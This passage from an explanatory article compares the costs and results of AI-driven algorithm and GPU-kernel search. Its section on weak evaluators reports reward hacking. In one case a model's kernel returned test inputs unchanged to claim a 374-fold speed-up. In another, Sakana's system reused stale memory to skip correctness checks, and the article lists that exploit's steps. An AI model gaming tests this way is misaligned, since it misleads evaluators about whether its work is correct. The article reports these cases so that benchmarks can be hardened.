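| Kimi K2.6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Yet GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 65 percent of the Level 2 tasks. The average is low because a few large losses outweigh many small gains. The benchmark uses the geometric mean, so, for example, three speed-ups of 1.2 and one of 0.3 average 0.85. A user would keep PyTorch for the fourth task, raising the average to about 1.15. Wei and colleagues' assembly benchmark already scores programs this way, so its averages are not directly comparable with those in the table.

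The stricter results also come from five independent attempts per task, without feedback, and newer models have come out since May 2026. Systems that test and revise their kernels can do better. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported that an evolutionary search produced speed-ups of up to 2.5 times over ordinary PyTorch, on tasks they had designed to be harder to cheat on.

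Making a kernel faster can also increase its memory use. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28 percent had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which could keep a large model from fitting on the chip.

### How weak evaluators produce false speed-ups

Search favours any program that raises the score, even one that does so by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues give an example with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The benchmark's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test input and returned it unchanged. The kernel passed and recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

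Other tasks had similar gaps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes one that subtracts 2 from every input and then applies ReLU. The inputs are between 0 and 1, so the answer is always zero, and a kernel can pass without reading them. Another task averages the output of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the answer is always 1/n. Returning 1/n is a correct simplification, so the flaw is in the task.

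In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). Outsiders who tested the kernels could not confirm these figures. Clark (2025) recounts in *Import AI 401* that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged this within days.

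Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this type can work:

1. The evaluator runs the reference program, which writes the correct answer to memory.
2. It releases that memory but does not erase it.
3. The new kernel asks for space for its own output and receives the same memory.
4. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads the old answer and accepts it.

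The kernel finishes almost instantly because it has done no work. An evaluator can prevent this by overwriting the memory first, or by running the new kernel before the reference.

Lange and colleagues, most of whom work at Sakana, later measured the effect of such flaws. They ran a new version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49x, which is still a gain, but most of the apparent improvement had come from the benchmark's flaws. Some of the kernels that exploited the flaws had recorded speed-ups of 50x to 120x.

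Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels remained useful after filtering. For each of 59 tasks in a comparison, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the fastest archived kernel that passed a check for cheating or merely calling PyTorch, if any did.

This problem, known as reward hacking, also occurs outside GPU code. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied thousands of runs with three leading models, on GPU kernels and other algorithms. It defines reward hacking as improving an easily computed substitute measure while performance on the real goal stays the same or gets worse.

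Better tests reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues' hidden tests multiply the usual inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 catches the false ReLU kernel, because ReLU should turn negative inputs into zero. The tests keep the same input shapes because tuning a kernel to one shape is legitimate, so a kernel that passes may still fail on other shapes. Lange and colleagues also had language models inspect kernels before running them, but the models judged correctness accurately only 73 to 82 percent of the time. Most programs that people want to tune lack an exact check like the one for AlphaTensor's schemes.

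## Which approach costs less once pretraining is counted?

A single search with a foundation model usually costs far less than AlphaTensor's or AlphaDev's training run, even after adding a fair share of the model's pretraining cost. The search can cost more if the full pretraining cost is divided among only a few tasks. But the published costs are mostly for different problems, so they are more useful for comparing the price of a run than for comparing what each approach achieves for the same money.

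### Three ways to count

Let S be the cost of the search and P the cost of pretraining the model. One can then count:

- the search alone, S
- the search plus a share of pretraining, S + P/n, where n is the number of tasks for which people use the model
- the search plus all of the pretraining, S + P.

Someone who downloads or rents an existing model pays only for the search, while someone who had to train a model for this one task would also pay the full cost of pretraining. The fairest general comparison adds a share of the pretraining cost to the search cost, because a foundation model serves many other purposes.

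For AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, P is zero and all three counts agree, since their networks learned everything during the run itself.

Companies that sell access to their own models have to recover the pretraining cost from the price per token, so adding P/n to a customer's bill may count part of that cost twice. This does not apply to open models, which anyone can run without paying the developer.

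### What a run costs

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, has the best-documented costs of the evolutionary searches. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* and used it to look for cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines may wrap around the edges.

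According to the paper's supplement, a run that generates two million programs takes two days on five ordinary servers and 15 Nvidia A100 chips, each running the open language model StarCoder. The run costs $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud and uses 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about 0.5 percent of the energy used to train StarCoder. Pretraining therefore used about 200 times as much energy as the search. If it also cost 200 times as much, it cost $160,000 to $280,000. The true figure could well be higher, because the search ran partly on ordinary servers, which are cheap to rent.

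*Learning to Discover at Test Time* puts the cost of tuning at about $500 per problem. Its method, TTT-Discover, makes 25,600 attempts with the open model gpt-oss-120b and trains the model as it goes. At 19,000 tokens per attempt, that is 486 million tokens, priced at about $1 per million. One problem came from a public competition to write the fastest GPU code for an operation called TriMul. On an A100 chip, TTT-Discover's code took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. On the newer H100, it took 1,161, compared with 1,371.

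The table assumes that pretraining gpt-oss-120b cost $5 million, which is only a guess at the order of magnitude. The shares are for 10,000 tasks:

| | Search alone | With a share of pretraining | With all of the pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor, main run | $866,000 (estimated) | $866,000 (estimated) | $866,000 (estimated) |
| AlphaDev, one run at most | $79,000 (estimated) | $79,000 (estimated) | $79,000 (estimated) |
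| FunSearch, two million programs | $800–1,400 (disclosed) | $820–1,430 (estimated) | $161,000–281,000 (estimated) |
| TTT-Discover, one GPU kernel | $500 (disclosed) | $1,000 (assumed P) | $5 million (assumed P) |

Prices explain only part of the gap between AlphaTensor and TTT-Discover, because AlphaTensor also used more computation. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. At those rates, the TTT-Discover run would need about 5 × 10²⁰ operations even if every token used all 120 billion parameters. The lowest estimate for AlphaTensor is more than 50 times as high.

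Some searches need far fewer attempts. *ShinkaEvolve* reports beating AlphaEvolve's circle packing with 150 programs, but gives no price. If each program took 19,000 tokens at $10 per million, the total would be about $30. For AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues say only that thousands of samples are enough, which is too vague to include in the table.

At these prices, staff time costs more than tokens. Google DeepMind says it set up most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical experiments within hours. At $300,000 a year, a researcher's time costs about $1,200 a day, more than twice the cost of the TTT-Discover run.

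### How the share falls with use

The more tasks a model serves, the less of its pretraining each one has to carry. The table shows P/n for three pretraining costs. The 154 tasks are those in AlgoTune, the benchmark for speeding up known code:

| Pretraining cost | 1 task | 154 tasks | 10,000 tasks | 1 million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 (StarCoder, upper estimate) | $280,000 | $1,800 | $28 | $0.28 |
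| $5 million (assumed) | $5 million | $32,500 | $500 | $5 |
| $100 million (assumed) | $100 million | $649,000 | $10,000 | $100 |

AlgoTune's fixed budget per task makes the search costs comparable, but it doesn't include pretraining, which may have cost a hundred times as much for one model as for another.

The break-even point is the number of tasks at which both approaches cost the same:

n = P / (cost of training from scratch − S).

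With P = $5 million and S = $500, a foundation model becomes cheaper than AlphaTensor's run from the sixth task and cheaper than AlphaDev's from the 64th. With P = $100 million, those thresholds rise to 116 and 1,274 tasks. This assumes that each task would otherwise need its own run from scratch. That was roughly true of AlphaDev, but AlphaTensor covered many matrix sizes in one run. Popular models handle far more than a thousand tasks, so pretraining rarely changes which approach costs less.

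Equal shares assign too little of the cost to large searches, though, because a search with 25,600 attempts uses the model much more than a single question does. Dividing the cost by tokens is fairer. If a model that cost $5 million to pretrain processes 10 trillion tokens before it is retired, pretraining adds 50 cents per million tokens. The TTT-Discover run's share would then be about $243, which still leaves its total below $1,000.

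### Falling prices

The cost of the search itself is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

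Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

If these rates applied, a $500 search would cost about $38 a year later at the 13-fold rate, or $50 to $100 at the lower rate. The estimated cost of AlphaTensor's run has fallen only about eightfold since 2022. That estimate includes only the savings from cheaper chips, because repeating the run means training the same network again. A language-model search can also switch to a more efficient model.

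It is unclear how well the benchmark trend carries over to algorithm search. Answering an exam question is a much shorter task than working on an open problem, and the cost of TTT-Discover includes training as well as generation. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article also objected that investors subsidise AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may not reflect lower costs.

### When testing costs more than generating

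The $500 for TTT-Discover covers the language model but not the computers that test its programs. *CURIO*, which studies similar discovery problems, allows each candidate between 530 and 1,100 seconds and up to two processors. If all 25,600 attempts used the maximum time and both processors, testing would take about 15,600 processor-hours. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, testing would cost about $780, more than the language model.

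The difference can be much larger for AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues write that it is feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. A thousand such evaluations would take 100,000 hours, which would be more than a third of AlphaTensor's main run if those were chip-hours. Most candidates probably need much less, because faulty programs fail the easy tests first. Still, a search that draws few samples can use a lot of compute, and falling token prices may do little to lower the cost of searches whose main expense is testing.

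### Runs that fail

A price per run is misleading if most runs fail. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found the record 512-point cap set in eight dimensions. If each run cost as much as the one in the supplement, one success took 35 runs on average and cost $28,000 to $49,000. That is still less than the upper estimate for one AlphaDev run, but the difference is no longer a factor of 50 or more.

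The price in the supplement is also based on StarCoder, a model that did not fully succeed. The run it describes looks for an admissible set, a collection of up to 3,003 strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that mathematicians use to build large cap sets. None of the five StarCoder runs found a complete set, while two of five runs with Google's model Codey did. StarCoder's incomplete sets were still good enough to improve on the best earlier result about cap sets.

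*Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports results for every problem its team attempted, not only the successes. The estimates for AlphaTensor and AlphaDev cover one run each, so they need the same correction as FunSearch's.

### What later models may have read

The AlphaTensor paper appeared in October 2022 and the AlphaDev paper in June 2023. The training data of language models trained since then may include both, along with the flip-graph papers and the published schemes. AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 models, and its users can also put research papers in the prompt.

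Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result is a clear sign that a model did not retrieve the answer from its training data. This is convincing for the result itself, but the model may still have learned from earlier papers a useful method or which targets are within reach. If AlphaTensor's paper helped a later search, part of the $866,000 was also a cost of that search, and none of the three counts includes it.

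AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 multiplications seems unlikely to have been copied directly, because the evolved program started its search from random numbers. But the model's training data may have included the earlier publication that announced a similar result.

One can look for this effect by comparing results on problems from before and after a model's training. *ShinkaEvolve* describes a search for better ways to prompt language models on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The search used questions from 2024, and the resulting prompting method helped less on questions from 2023 than on those from 2025, perhaps because the models had already seen the older ones. A similar test for matrix multiplication could run the same search with two equally capable models, one trained only on text from before October 2022.

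### Comparisons on the same problem

The best-known comparison is between AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve on 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaEvolve got the better result in standard arithmetic, but it had a wider choice of coefficients. We can't compare their costs because AlphaEvolve's cost is unknown.

FunSearch provides better evidence that pretraining helps. In the supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the language model with random code changes and kept the rest of the system. They tuned the changes by hand so that the random version could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but they kept finding operations they had missed. Even after more than 50 million programs, 25 times as many as in the priced run, every random search was still at least 240 strings short of a complete set. Pretraining therefore saved computing and manual design. The random version still did better than they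 expected, and they credit this to the hand-written program around it and to the evolutionary loop.

The FunSearch team also compared it with a conventional logic solver on five sizes of admissible set. They split the problem for each size into 1,024 cases and ran the solver for at least 50 hours on every case, which comes to more than 51,000 hours per size. The solver found a complete set only for the smallest size, while FunSearch found one for the four smallest. The solver found sets for three sizes when given extra constraints that experts had worked out by hand. FunSearch found sets for all five after the team restricted it to a type of symmetry they had noticed in its results. The priced FunSearch run, for the largest size, takes 720 chip-hours and about 7,700 hours of testing on ordinary processors.

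These two comparisons hold up well against the objections. They used the same problems, the complete sets for the larger sizes were new, and the team reported how often FunSearch failed. Counting all of StarCoder's pretraining would make FunSearch much more expensive than the random search. But the random search had stopped improving, so a larger budget probably would not have helped it.

Comparisons between systems that use the same language model avoid the pretraining question, since both systems have the same pretraining cost P and their model was trained on the same papers. The tests of *CodeEvolve* against other open-source systems are comparisons of this kind.

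*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests whether training the model during the search is worthwhile. It replaces the training with written notes in the model's prompt on what has worked so far. The notes gave better scores in every setting tested, across three models and five mathematical tasks. In one set of tests, using TTT-Discover with an 8-billion-parameter model, they also cut the number of operations by 83 to 85 percent and the running time, excluding evaluation, by 48 to 58 percent.

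Methods that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of compute. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* gives TTT-Discover and its untrained competitors 25,600 attempts each, but TTT-Discover also uses compute for training. The paper acknowledges another weakness in its comparison with the evolutionary system OpenEvolve, whose prompts grew so long that many of its attempts ran out of space before the model finished its answer.

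Ordinary search programs matched some of AlphaTensor's and AlphaDev's results within seconds or minutes on one machine, and these are still the clearest comparisons on the same problem. The programs need no pretraining, so they cost less than the systems in the table on any of the three counts, although their designers already knew which results were possible.
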